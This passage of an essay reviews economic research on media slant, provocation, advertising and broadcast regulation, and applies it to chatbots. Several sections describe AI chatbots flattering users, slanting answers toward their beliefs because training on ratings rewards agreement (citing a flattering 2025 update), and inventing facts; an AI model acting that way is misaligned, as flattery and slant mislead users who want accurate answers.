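*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) compares how much readers and owners influence a newspaper's slant, which it measures by vocabulary. In Congress in 2005, for example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro collected many phrases that one party used more than the other, then scored 429 local daily newspapers by whether the language in their news pages was closer to that of Republicans or Democrats. The score ranks papers against one another but doesn't measure their accuracy.

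Newspapers in Republican areas sounded more Republican. Readers' politics explained 22% of the differences in slant between newspapers in the same state. Who owned the newspaper explained 4%, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The average newspaper's slant was close to the one that would have earned it the most money. Moving one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant would have cost a newspaper roughly 18% of its variable profit, though that estimate is very imprecise.

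The 22% probably understates readers' influence, because Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that about 63% of the variation in their slant score is measurement error. They also tested whether papers had shaped local opinion rather than the reverse. They predicted each area's politics from church attendance between 1972 and 1998, which newspapers are unlikely to have influenced, and found that the link to slant was about as strong as before.

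This is good evidence for demand-driven slant, but it doesn't show whether competition increases slant. Few American cities had more than one daily paper by 2005, so Gentzkow and Shapiro treated each paper as a local monopoly. Their results also fit both demand-driven models, because a publisher would print much the same words whether it wanted to please conservatives or to make them think the paper was accurate.

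In 1924, hundreds of American cities had competing papers, most with a past or present tie to one of the two parties. In *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014) used circulation figures for individual towns to measure what readers wanted. In towns where the Republican vote share was 10 percentage points higher, Republican papers sold 10% more relative to Democratic ones. Papers of the same party also took readers from each other. When a second Republican paper entered a town with one paper of each party, the first Republican paper's circulation fell by 4% relative to the Democratic paper's.

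Among places with similar politics, each additional Republican paper already in the market made a new paper 15 percentage points less likely to choose the Republican side. A simple comparison of towns could mislead, because a town with several Republican papers may be more Republican than its voting record suggests, which would give new papers a reason to be Republican too. The researchers therefore used the politics of nearby markets to estimate such hidden differences. They concluded that competition made the press considerably more diverse and offset a strong incentive to serve only the local majority. In their simulations, giving one owner the sole right to publish in a market reduced diversity.

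That supports segmentation, but not the stronger result that rivals take more extreme positions than their readers. A party label has only two values, so it shows which side a paper took but not how extreme it was. The study therefore can't show whether a Republican paper became more strident when a Democratic one opened nearby.

### What cable channels and local stations did

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, scored transcripts of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC much as the newspaper study had scored articles. Fox and MSNBC both launched in the mid-1990s. MSNBC at first had hosts from across the political spectrum, and its language stayed close to CNN's. Around 2006 it adopted a more liberal format and moved left, while Fox moved further right. The gap between the channels widened from 2000 to 2012.

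Martin and Yurukoglu separated viewers' preferences from the channels' influence on them by comparing towns where Fox had different channel numbers. The numbers differed mostly by accident of when each cable company found room for Fox, and people watch channels with low numbers more. Lowering Fox's channel number by one standard deviation added 2.5 minutes of Fox viewing a week and raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points among the people who watched more because of it. Viewers also preferred channels that agreed with them. In 2008, a person whose politics exactly matched Fox's was about 45% more likely to watch Fox than MSNBC.

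Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox would have had more viewers if it had been more centrist, and that its actual slant was close to the one that would have most influenced elections. This is consistent with an owner giving up money for politics but doesn't prove it, because cable channels also earn fees from the companies that carry them, and a small, devoted audience can bring in higher fees than a larger, indifferent one. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, publishers also give up readers by taking positions more extreme than any of their readers hold, and they do so purely for profit. Martin and Yurukoglu studied only three channels, so they couldn't test the effect of ownership directly.

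The best evidence for an owner's influence comes from local television. *Local News and National Politics* (2019), by Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain, compares stations that the conglomerate Sinclair Broadcast Group bought in 2017 with other stations in the same markets. The acquired stations covered national politics more and local politics less. Their coverage also moved to the right, and they lost a small part of their audience. Viewer demand is a poor explanation for these changes, because a new owner wouldn't have changed the viewers' politics.

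Sinclair may not have lost money by shifting its coverage toward national news and to the right. A national segment made once and shown on many stations costs less than local reporting, and the saving could outweigh a small loss of viewers. But the saving explains the shift to national news better than the shift to the right, since a neutral segment would be just as cheap to share. The owner's preference seems to have contributed to the rightward shift.

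This can be true even though ownership explained so little of newspapers' slant. The 4% describes owners in general, many of whom may only want to make money, so it could hide the influence of a few who are committed to a slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro also found no clear shift in slant towards the new owner's other papers after three important changes of newspaper ownership between 2000 and 2005. An owner can evidently impose a slant, but most newspaper owners seem not to have done so.

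### Which of these conditions hold for chatbots

The 3/2 result depends on price competition, and most people pay nothing for a chatbot. Without prices, the outcome depends on the audience. Gentzkow and colleagues consider a public divided into two camps, some of whom will ignore the news unless it leans their way. Two free outlets then each adopt the slant that one camp likes best, and nothing more extreme. Jimmy Chan and Wing Suen, whose work they describe, assume opinions that vary continuously and find that two competing outlets take the same position. Free chatbots should therefore separate politically only if many people would refuse a neutral one, and even then companies have little reason to make them more slanted than their users want. The argument for slant beyond what users want applies to the few who subscribe.

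Politics also matters less when people choose a chatbot than when they choose a newspaper. In the model, *k* is close to zero for somebody who wants help with a spreadsheet, and nobody gains by slanting when readers don't mind contradiction. But *k* could be large when the same person asks about abortion. A company's persona has to handle both requests, and a lean that pleases the user on abortion may make them distrust the product's help with the spreadsheet.

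Segmentation doesn't seem to require that people use only one outlet. Many households in 1924 read more than one paper, and publishers still took different sides, partly because advertisers pay less for readers they can reach elsewhere. But whether people end up well informed does depend on their habits. Chatbot users often have several products, but they get the benefit Mullainathan and Shleifer describe only if they ask the same political question of two chatbots that lean in opposite directions. Surveys of use don't measure how many people do this. If the leading chatbots lean the same way, a second opinion adds little. Chatbots also sometimes invent facts, which Mullainathan and Shleifer's model rules out, and a reader can't correct an invention just by adding facts from another chatbot.

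Users quickly learn whether some answers are true and almost never learn whether others are. Code either runs or fails, so a company whose chatbot slanted its answers about code to suit users' expectations would soon lose users. But a user who asks whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs will probably never learn whether the answer was right. People also press the thumbs-up button moments after reading a reply, when they have little to judge it by except what they already believed. Training on those ratings would therefore reward agreement even if every user wanted accuracy. OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 fits this explanation, but it fits Mullainathan and Shleifer's equally well, because we can't tell from the ratings whether users believed the flattering answers or merely enjoyed them.

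This difference affects what might reduce slant. If independent testers checked chatbots' political answers against good evidence and published the results, users who want accuracy would have a reason to switch. Users who want agreement would ignore the results or use them to find the chatbot that leans their way.

An owner's willingness to lose money could matter more for chatbots than for newspapers. Few companies can build a leading model, and some of them can fund it from other businesses or investors, so they can survive losing users for years. A newspaper that gave up 18% of its variable profit for its owner's politics might not have lasted that long. No comparable estimate exists for chatbots, and seven well-known products are too few for a comparison to separate the influence of owners from that of users. A better test would follow the Sinclair study. If a chatbot's slant changed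 soon after a change of owner, while its users and its rivals' slant stayed the same, the owner would be the likely cause.

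## Do audiences want provocative media, and who pays for it?

Media can attract a large audience without pleasing it, although the economic models above mostly assume that people choose the product they like best. Suppose a local news site puts the headline "Your council thinks you're an idiot" above a story about new recycling bins. A resident clicks but doesn't enjoy the story. He trusts the site less the next time it announces a scandal, and he would never pay for a subscription. The site still earns money from his visit because an advertiser paid to appear beside the story.

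Attention, enjoyment, trust and willingness to pay are different audience responses, and each needs its own evidence. Attention is the easiest to measure, so it probably influences companies the most.

### How much outrage popular programmes contain

Tufts Now's *Left is Mean but Right is Meaner* (2011) describes how the sociologist Sarah Sobieraj and the political scientist Jeffrey Berry counted provocative language in American political commentary over ten weeks in spring 2009. Four researchers checked evening cable shows, national talk radio, political blogs and newspaper columns for 13 kinds of "outrage", such as name-calling and misleading exaggeration. They found at least one instance in every television episode, 98.8% of radio programmes and 82.8% of blog posts. Conservative material averaged 15.57 instances per programme, post or column, and liberal material 10.32.

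A long programme can easily contain one instance of outrage, so the frequency is more informative. Berry and Sobieraj, in *The Roots and Impact of Outrage-Mongering in U.S. Political Opinion Media*, found roughly one instance every two minutes on the main Fox and MSNBC commentary shows. They found almost no outrage in the work of ten widely syndicated newspaper columnists from 1955 and from 1975, even though those years fell in or near the struggles over civil rights, Vietnam and Watergate. Columns in 2009 averaged nearly six instances each.

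These counts measure what outlets supplied. Sobieraj and Berry chose top-rated shows and widely read blogs. Unpopular shows might have contained just as much outrage, so the counts don't show whether outrage attracted the audience. They argue that outlets once used inoffensive material to reach the widest possible public, and now need something that stands out among many rivals. That fits the models in which a niche gets its own product once there are enough channels. But Sobieraj and Berry also point to changes in regulation and technology over the same decades, and the counts don't isolate the effect of competition from those changes. Demand also changes with events. Berry told Tufts Now (2013) that Fox's ratings rose after Barack Obama's election in 2008 because the channel "had a better product to sell".

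### What a rude debate gains and loses

To isolate the effect of rudeness, Mutz and Reeves (2005) hired actors to play two candidates for Congress in *The New Videomalaise* and filmed their debates twice, with the same positions and arguments. In the polite version, the candidates waited their turn and conceded some of each other's points. In the rude version, they interrupted, rolled their eyes and made remarks such as "You're really missing the point here". Each participant watched 20 minutes of one version alone.

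In the first experiment, with 67 people, those who saw the rude version of the debate had less trust in politicians, Congress and the American system of government afterward. The result held in a second experiment, with 155 people, which added a group who watched a video about basketball instead. Trust was about the same after the polite debate as after the basketball video, but lower after the rude debate. Viewers found the rude version more entertaining, no less informative, and more worth watching again. In a third experiment, electrodes on the hands of 16 viewers recorded more physical arousal during the rude exchanges.

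Rudeness therefore increased viewers' attention and enjoyment but reduced their trust in politics in general. Their ratings of the two candidates didn't consistently fall, and Mutz and Reeves didn't measure trust in the programme itself. A broadcaster in this position gains viewers while the harm falls on others, so it has little commercial reason to be more polite.

The loss of trust was also temporary. Researchers telephoned participants about a month later and found no remaining difference between the groups. Mutz and Reeves suggest that repeated exposure could keep trust low, but they didn't test this.

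People who avoid arguments in daily life lost the most trust, while those who enjoy arguments lost none. According to Good Authority, a politics site, people usually choose whether to watch uncivil television, and those who choose it may be the least sensitive to it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how rudeness affects a random viewer than of how rude shows affect their own audiences. For the same reason, a chatbot that is rude by default could do more harm than one that is rude only to people who request it.

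### What people click

The website Upworthy tested several headlines for the same story by showing them to different visitors at random. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, which involved more than 53,000 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. In one trial, 0.21% of the visitors who saw a headline asking supporters of American troops to give up 12 minutes clicked on it. For the same story, 0.92% clicked on a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work.

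Most differences were much smaller. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise clicks per 10,000 showings from 139 to about 142. The effect on any one reader is tiny, but it gives a site with hundreds of millions of showings a reason to write more negative headlines.

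Negative language isn't always provocative. Words related to sadness increased clicks, words related to anger had no clear effect, and fearful or moral words reduced clicks. In a more exploratory analysis, headlines whose words suggested outrage, which the researchers treated as a blend of simpler emotions, got more clicks. The trials are therefore stronger evidence that negative headlines attract clicks than that angry ones do.

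Anger seems to matter more when people respond in public. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* reports that posts about the opposing political side were especially likely to attract comments and "angry" reactions. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people share things partly to show others their views, whereas clicks are private. Most conversations with chatbots are also private, so evidence about clicks may apply to them better than evidence about shares.

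Because Upworthy assigned headlines at random, the trials are strong evidence that wording changed how many people clicked. But people click before reading the story, so a click shows that they were curious, not whether they liked the story. The trials also don't show whether a site full of negative headlines would keep more readers over a year. Upworthy's click rates fell as the site aged, and Robertson and colleagues think its style worked best while it was new. A provocative chatbot could lose its appeal in the same way.

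### What people say they want

Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting which ones a user would respond to, for example by replying or by lingering for two minutes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the top ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

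| What participants judged | Difference between the ranked feed and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Wanting more such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
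| Wanting more such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. Yet users liked its tweets only slightly more overall, and liked its political tweets less. Time spent on a feed is therefore poor evidence that people want its political content.

Milli and colleagues then made a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted, out of the roughly 20 that person had judged. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but mostly because it had fewer tweets by political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Many people apparently dislike hostility mainly when it targets their own side. A chatbot trained on such answers could end up insulting only the people its user dislikes.

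Survey answers have no consequences for respondents, who may give the ones that sound respectable, so the answers don't prove how people would behave. Participants may also have tired of answering questions about one tweet after another. Milli and colleagues note that their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study is good evidence that behaviour and stated wishes differ, but it can't establish which better reflects what is good for the user.

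### Do people choose provocation knowingly?

In interviews with Berry and Sobieraj, fans of provocative programmes described them as safe places to hear about politics without the arguments and embarrassment that a conversation with acquaintances might bring. Hosts told these fans they were intelligent, hard-working and well informed, so the same programme can be provocative towards outsiders and sycophantic towards its audience. People who have listened to the same host for years have also had many chances to stop. Milli and colleagues also cite research on extreme YouTube channels, which found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites. On this evidence, a company that offers provocation is giving people something they know they like.

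The evidence against this view comes mostly from smaller and quicker choices. One theory holds that automatic behaviour, such as lingering on a tweet, reveals impulses that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. The low ratings for political tweets fit this theory. So does a survey by Steve Rathje and colleagues, cited by Milli and colleagues, in which American adults thought that social media platforms amplify hostile and emotional content but shouldn't. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* lists studies that connect negative news with sadness, anger, stress and anxiety. People could feel all of these and still keep reading it.

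Twitter users could switch to the chronological feed, but staying with the ranked feed does not necessarily mean they accepted it. They may have left the setting alone out of habit, and other studies have found that users struggle to get the recommendations they want even when a site gives them controls.

Both sides can be right about different products. People who seek out a provocative host probably know what they are getting, but people who come across an angry post in a feed didn't choose to see it. Users who pick a sarcastic persona from a menu are like the host's audience. If the default persona ends its replies with a partisan jibe to keep the conversation going, its users are more like people scrolling through the feed.

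None of this measures regret directly, because participants judged tweets on the day and weren't asked again later. Giving people a calmer product and seeing whether they miss the provocation would be more convincing. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues came close to this when they moved hostile posts lower in people's Twitter feeds. Milli and colleagues report that people liked and shared posts as much as before. That suggests hostility contributed little to those kinds of engagement, although people may have spent less time on the site.

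### How advertising freed newspapers from parties

Whether provocation is profitable also depends on who funds the outlet. In the early 1880s, most American newspapers were officially tied to a political party. A partisan paper gave up some control over its content in return for loyal subscribers, access to party meetings and contracts to print public notices. Brooklyn, for example, allowed up to $100,000 for four official party papers to publish its new laws.

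Advertising helped newspapers do without party support. *Newspapers and Parties* (Petrova, 2011) found that where advertising brought in more money, papers were more likely to be independent of parties, and new papers were more likely to start out independent. In a 2009 working paper covering 7,319 newspapers listed in an advertising agency's directory, Petrova estimates that a newspaper was 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to be independent where advertising was one standard deviation more profitable. She attributes 32% of the growth in independent papers between 1881 and 1886 to rising advertising rates.

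The relationship could run the other way if independent papers were able to charge advertisers more. Petrova therefore looked at local advertising rules in Massachusetts, many of which followed a scandal over a patent-medicine advertisement painted on a rock near Niagara Falls. Rules against outdoor advertising removed a competitor and made newspaper space more valuable, while rules against handing out papers and leaflets made it less valuable. Neither had an obvious connection with party politics. Independence again rose with the value of advertising. The estimated effect of 44 to 73 percentage points is too large to take literally, but it supports the view that advertising was a cause.

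Petrova stresses that independence meant an editor could print what he wanted, not that the paper was less biased. Among weeklies, which made up about 90% of the sample, independent papers had smaller circulations than partisan ones. This counts against the idea that advertisers simply rewarded bland papers with mass appeal, as they do in the models where advertising pulls rivals to the centre. Some editors may have used advertising money to say what they thought. Parties also kept their influence where they had more to offer. County capitals had more printing contracts to hand out and fewer independent papers, even though they were richer and had higher advertising rates.

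### When advertisers abandoned talk radio

Advertisers have more power over content when many of them act together. On February 29, 2012, Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host with about 14 million weekly listeners, began a three-day attack on Sandra Fluke, a law student who had argued that student health insurance should cover contraception. He called her a "slut". According to Salon's *Our outrageous media created the Tea Party* (2013), an excerpt from a book by Berry and Sobieraj, he lost more than 50 advertisers in little over a week. Political Wire's *Advertisers Flee Right Wing Radio* (2012) reports that his distributor circulated a list of 98 advertisers that wanted to avoid offensive or controversial programmes. The list gave five other hosts as examples, so his remarks seem to have cost his competitors money too.

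The size of the loss is uncertain. Cumulus Media, which carried Limbaugh's show on 40 stations, reported a $2.4 million fall in revenue connected with syndicated talk shows in the first quarter of 2013. That figure comes from *On Limbaugh's Advertiser Losses, Cumulus CEO says* (Carusone, 2013), published by Media Matters, which had campaigned for the boycott. Limbaugh denied responsibility. The Christian Science Monitor's *Rush Limbaugh blame game* notes that his contract was about to expire, which gave both sides a reason to argue over his commercial value. Another radio company, Dial Global, named advertisers' reaction to a talk host's remarks as one of three causes of its financial trouble, according to Daily Kos' *The Cumulus and Dial Global radio networks have been adversely impacted* (2012).

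Limbaugh kept most of his audience, which a Macmillan textbook puts at 14.25 million in 2008 and 13.25 million in 2015. Pew Research Center (2015) ranked news and talk as the second most popular radio format in 2014, behind country music. But industry executives told the *Wall Street Journal* that advertising on talk stations had come to cost about half as much as on music stations with comparable audiences, according to the Benton Institute's summary, *Talk Radio's Advertising Problem*. At that price, a talk station needs about twice as many listeners to earn the same advertising income. Charging devoted listeners directly would avoid the discount, but only if they would pay for something they had always heard free.

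Local businesses and direct-response advertisers, such as flower-delivery firms, kept buying time on conservative programmes, according to the same report, quoted in Media Partners Worldwide's *WSJ Discusses Talkradio’s Advertising Problem*. Direct-response advertisers ask listeners to order at once and can count the orders, so a loyal audience is valuable to them however the host attracted it. A national brand has less reason to buy time on these programmes, because it also sells to people the host has offended and can reach many of his listeners through other programmes.

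Other companies had paid for the show without knowing it. In WNYC Studios' *Advertisers Who Don't Know They're Advertising*, a journalist who had phoned Limbaugh's sponsors recalled that one bought leftover slots in bulk and couldn't choose when its advertisements ran. Netflix told her that its advertisement had run by accident during a news break. Such buyers fund any programme that attracts an audience, until someone tells the public where their money goes. The controversy also gave Limbaugh free publicity and benefited his opponents. Democratic campaign committees used his remarks to raise money, and liberal television hosts discussed them for hours on air.

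Advertisers may find it harder to restrain chatbots than radio hosts. Campaigners could listen to Limbaugh's show and list every sponsor, but they can't listen to millions of private conversations. A company whose advertisement appears beside an obscene reply may not find out unless the user posts a screenshot. Advertisers are therefore more likely to respond to a chatbot's public reputation than to what it usually says, and a persona that provokes people only in private could keep its advertisers for a long time.

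## What did broadcast standards restrain, and what followed when they ended?

For most of the twentieth century, American broadcasters had to follow content rules as well as please audiences and advertisers. Their trade association wrote some of the rules, and the federal government wrote others. Some limited permissive content, such as sex and violence, while others limited slant. Several ended in the 1980s. The clearest change in programming followed the end of the Fairness Doctrine in 1987, though it also had other causes.

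### How the industry policed itself

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) learned early that competitors rarely restrain themselves voluntarily. In 1926 the government lost its power to assign radio frequencies, and stations began to drown out one another's signals. The NAB asked all 536 stations to promise in writing to keep their old frequencies and hours, but only 150 responded, according to MacCarthy's *Broadcast Self-Regulation* (1995). Every station would have been better off if all had kept the promise, but a station that kept it alone would have lost listeners to the others. The interference lasted until Congress created a federal regulator in 1927.

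The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) wrote its first radio code in 1928, partly to keep the new regulator out of programming, but the code had no means of enforcement. A stricter code in 1939 told stations not to sell airtime for controversial opinions. Father Charles Coughlin, a far-right priest, had reached a national audience by buying such time. Stations increasingly turned him away, and he was off the air about a year later. In 1945 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, ruled that they should sell time for controversial views. The NAB then turned its code into an unenforced guide.

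The NAB's television code, in force from 1952, had more effect. Under it, stations were supposed to avoid making violence or illicit sex look attractive and to show the punishment that followed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reported in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982) that by 1978 more than 65% of commercial stations subscribed, and that they accounted for about 85% of viewing. According to the same decision, NAB staff checked stations' programme records for one or two five-day periods a year, and a station that seriously broke the rules could lose the right to display the NAB's "Seal of Good Practice".

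Some advertisers told the NAB in 1965 that they preferred stations that subscribed to the code, so that penalty was less mild than it sounds. National advertisers also had to follow the code to get their commercials on the networks. An NAB official said that a station wouldn't want to be known for "bucking what appears to be a good system". Stations also hoped the code would keep the government from writing its own rules.

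The code was weakest where restraint would have cost broadcasters the most. In the 1960s cigarette companies provided a tenth of broadcast advertising revenue, and the NAB didn't restrict their commercials even as evidence grew that smoking was harmful. Congress eventually banned cigarette advertising on television.

### The family viewing hour

In 1974 congressional committees pressed the FCC to act on televised sex and violence. The FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, feared that formal rules might violate the First Amendment, so he tried persuasion. The Ninth Circuit's *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc.* (1979) lists five meetings with the industry and three public speeches in which he warned that the government might have to step in. In April 1975 the NAB announced a new rule that stations shouldn't show entertainment unsuitable for a general family audience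 in the first hour of network prime time or the hour before it, which meant 7 to 9 p.m. in the eastern United States.

Most action shows moved to later hours. *All in the Family*, a comedy about a bigoted father, also moved, although its network, CBS, called that an ordinary scheduling decision. The rule changed the hours at which provocative programmes aired but didn't require the networks to make fewer of them.

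Television writers and producers sued. In *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (1976), a federal court in California ruled that the FCC had violated the First Amendment by pressuring the networks and the NAB into adopting the family hour against their wishes. Stations could still choose to keep the family hour, but the NAB could no longer enforce it. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 1979 because it thought the FCC should have considered the dispute first. In 1983 the FCC decided that Wiley had persuaded the industry without coercing it. The case therefore left no lasting court ruling on how hard a regulator may push for "voluntary" standards.

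Pressure on advertisers seems to have reduced violence more than the family hour did. In 1976 a coalition that included the national parent-teacher association and the American Medical Association began recording which companies advertised on violent shows and threatened to boycott them. Advertisers moved their money, and MacCarthy reports that in the 1977–78 season the networks cancelled their weaker action shows, added no new ones and made the rest less violent. The court had already stopped the NAB from enforcing the family hour by then, so its code is an unlikely cause of the decline. The coalition declared victory and turned to other things, and action shows returned in the mid-1980s.

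### What the antitrust case reached

The Justice Department sued the NAB in June 1979. It argued that the television code restricted the supply of commercials and so raised their price. The code had eight sections on programmes and seven on advertising, and the lawsuit challenged only some of the advertising rules.

| Rules in the code | What they limited | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple products (section IX, paragraph 5) | Advertising two or more products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds | Judge ruled them unlawful in March 1982; NAB cancelled them in the settlement |
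| Advertising time (sections XIV and XV) | Minutes of commercials per hour, such as 9.5 in prime time for network stations | No ruling; NAB cancelled them in the settlement |
| Interruptions (sections XIV and XV) | The number of commercial breaks and of announcements in a row | No ruling; NAB cancelled them in the settlement |
| Programme standards (eight sections) | Sex, violence, children's programmes, news and other content | Not part of the case |

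The judge, Harold Greene, reasoned that the multiple-product rule forced a company with two products to buy 60 seconds when it might have wanted only 30. This artificially increased demand for airtime and hurt small companies the most. He left the other rules for trial, but the two sides settled first.

Under the settlement the court approved in November 1982, the NAB agreed not to adopt similar advertising rules for ten years. Each station could still limit its own commercials. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) said that the settlement wouldn't affect the other matters in the code.

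The NAB soon dropped the whole code anyway. Greene had rejected its argument that the code was voluntary, which made any joint rule backed by penalties look risky. MacCarthy also mentions that the FCC was less inclined to regulate and that broadcasters increasingly saw codes as a threat to their free speech. When Senator Paul Simon later asked the networks why they had no joint standards on violence, they cited antitrust law. Congress passed a temporary exemption in 1990, and the three main networks adopted joint standards in December 1992. The next year the Justice Department suggested that they could cooperate on violence standards without an exemption.

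It is hard to tell whether dropping the code made television more provocative. Action shows returned at about the same time, but the boycott campaign had also ended. The networks still had their own written standards, and a 1992 *TV Guide* study found that their programmes were less violent than those on cable.

### How the Fairness Doctrine discouraged controversy

The FCC set out the Fairness Doctrine in 1949. It required every licensed station to cover controversial issues that mattered to its community and to give opposing views a reasonable chance to be heard. A station that refused to cooperate could lose its licence, but a complaint more often meant paying legal fees and giving away airtime.

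The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). In November 1964, a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, had broadcast a preacher's two-minute attack on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply. The station's owner offered to sell it to him at $7.50 for 15 minutes, the rate the preacher had paid. The FCC ordered the station to give Cook the time free, and the Court upheld the order by eight votes to none.

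The Court's main argument was scarcity. More people want to broadcast than there are frequencies, so the government must license some and turn others away. It can therefore require those with licences to let other views be heard. The same argument doesn't apply to newspapers, because a new one needs no frequency. The Court added that it would reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced coverage of controversial issues.

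A free reply as long as the preacher's paid slot would have cancelled out the $7.50 the station earned from him, even before legal fees. A station could avoid this risk by playing music and airing just enough discussion to meet the first duty.

*Chilling the Internet?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1997), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how politicians exploited this incentive. In the 1964 election campaign, Democrats monitored conservative radio stations and sent them 1,035 letters, which produced 1,678 hours of free airtime. An official from the Kennedy administration later said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. The Supreme Court didn't know that the Democratic Party had also helped Cook with his complaint. Most stations that had carried the preacher dropped him. President Nixon's staff later threatened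 the television networks with similar complaints.

Companies and campaigners used the doctrine too. During a California referendum on recycling bottles, supporters told 500 stations that they would demand two free minutes for every minute of advertising the drinks industry bought. Two-thirds of the stations then refused the industry's advertisements.

These cases are good evidence that the doctrine kept some partisan material off the air, but they don't show how much. The FCC concluded in 1985 that the doctrine often discouraged controversial programmes, but it relied mainly on testimony from broadcasters, who had an interest in ending the doctrine. The FCC repealed it in August 1987.

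### Did repeal create talk radio?

In their 1997 journal article *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, Hazlett and Sosa counted the formats that stations reported to an industry yearbook. News, talk and public affairs made up 4.29% of formats on AM radio in 1975 and 27.60% in 1995. The share rose by about 2.4 percentage points in the 12 years to 1987, when the FCC repealed the Fairness Doctrine, and by 20.9 points in the next eight. Hazlett and Sosa found a statistically significant change after the repeal but little effect from a 1981 reform, when the FCC stopped telling radio stations how much informational programming to carry. They take the break in the trend after 1987 as evidence that the doctrine had worked like a tax on controversy.

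AM stations had another reason to change. FM radio has better sound, which matters more for music than for talk, and its share of listening overtook AM's in 1979. The number of FM stations doubled between 1975 and 1995, while the number of AM stations grew by 11%.

| Share of formats, % | AM, 1975 | AM, 1995 | FM, 1975 | FM, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 90.8 | 51.7 | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| News, talk and public affairs | 4.3 | 27.6 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
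| Other, such as religious and foreign-language | 4.9 | 20.7 | 5.6 | 13.0 |

Repeal applied equally to AM and FM, but news and talk gained only about three points on FM, so repeal alone can't explain the boom on AM. AM stations also took up formats that the doctrine hardly affected. For example, the yearbook listed no AM sports stations in 1975 and 325 in 1995. Many AM stations would probably have given up music whatever the FCC did.

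But FM's success doesn't explain the timing well. If it were the only cause, talk should have grown quickly in the early 1980s, soon after FM took the lead. Most plausibly, both causes contributed, because AM stations needed something to replace music and repeal made political talk a safer choice. Hazlett and Sosa reach a similar conclusion, though they put more weight on repeal.

Satellites also helped by letting one host reach hundreds of stations, and a small station could carry a national show for much less than the cost of producing local programmes all day. Satellite distribution was available before 1987, so it doesn't explain the timing by itself. But Rush Limbaugh's national show began in August 1988, a year after repeal, and its success gave other stations a reason to copy the format. National shows and repeal may also have reinforced each other, since under the doctrine every station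 that carried a controversial host could have faced its own demands for free time. The format counts don't separate national shows from local ones, so they can't show how much each cause contributed.

The rule Cook had used, which let people attacked on air demand time to reply, remained on the books until 2000, when a federal appeals court ordered the FCC to abolish it. Talk radio therefore boomed while one of the doctrine's strictest requirements was still formally in force, though stations may have expected the FCC to enforce it less.

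Hazlett and Sosa's data measure how much informational radio there was, not how provocative it was. A station that reports farm prices and council decisions counts the same as one whose host insults politicians. The high counts of outrage in 2009 came two decades after repeal, by which time cable television and the internet had also changed the market. Repeal very likely contributed to the growth of political talk, but the evidence that it made the talk more extreme is much weaker.

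### How indecency rules moved Howard Stern

American indecency rules limit how permissive broadcasts can be. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to act against a radio station for an afternoon broadcast of the comedian George Carlin's monologue about swear words. The Court reasoned that broadcasting is "uniquely pervasive" because it enters people's homes and children can easily hear it, rather than relying on scarcity as it had before.

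In 1995 an appeals court told the FCC to apply its indecency ban only between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. As with the family viewing hour, broadcasters can still air provocative material late at night.

The FCC can't censor a programme in advance but can punish the station afterwards, as Macmillan's *Dirty Words, Indecent Speech, and Hefty Fines* explains. Broadcasters unsure of the limit may restrict themselves more than the FCC requires. In 1937, after the FCC scolded NBC for a suggestive sketch with the film star Mae West, the networks banned her from the radio.

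Indecency rules for broadcasters don't cover subscription satellite radio, where the host Howard Stern moved after his sexual humour had brought his employers large fines. In 2004 the radio company Clear Channel dropped his show after the FCC proposed a fine of $495,000. That October he announced that he would move to Sirius, a satellite service, and he began there in January 2006 on a five-year deal worth about $500 million. The fines and the money both gave him a reason to leave. Congress raised the maximum fine for broadcasters tenfold, to $325,000 per violation, in June 2006, too late to have caused his move.

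Stern had roughly 12 million listeners on free radio. Sirius had about 600,000 subscribers when he signed and a little over three million when he arrived, so most of his old audience can't have followed him at first. Some who joined in between came for sport or had bought a car with a satellite radio. The rules therefore seem to have reduced the audience for his provocation without stopping him. His new show could be more explicit, but fewer people could come across it by accident. The move also fits Wildman and Owen's argument that direct payment favours programmes with small but devoted audiences.

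### What happened when fewer owners held more stations

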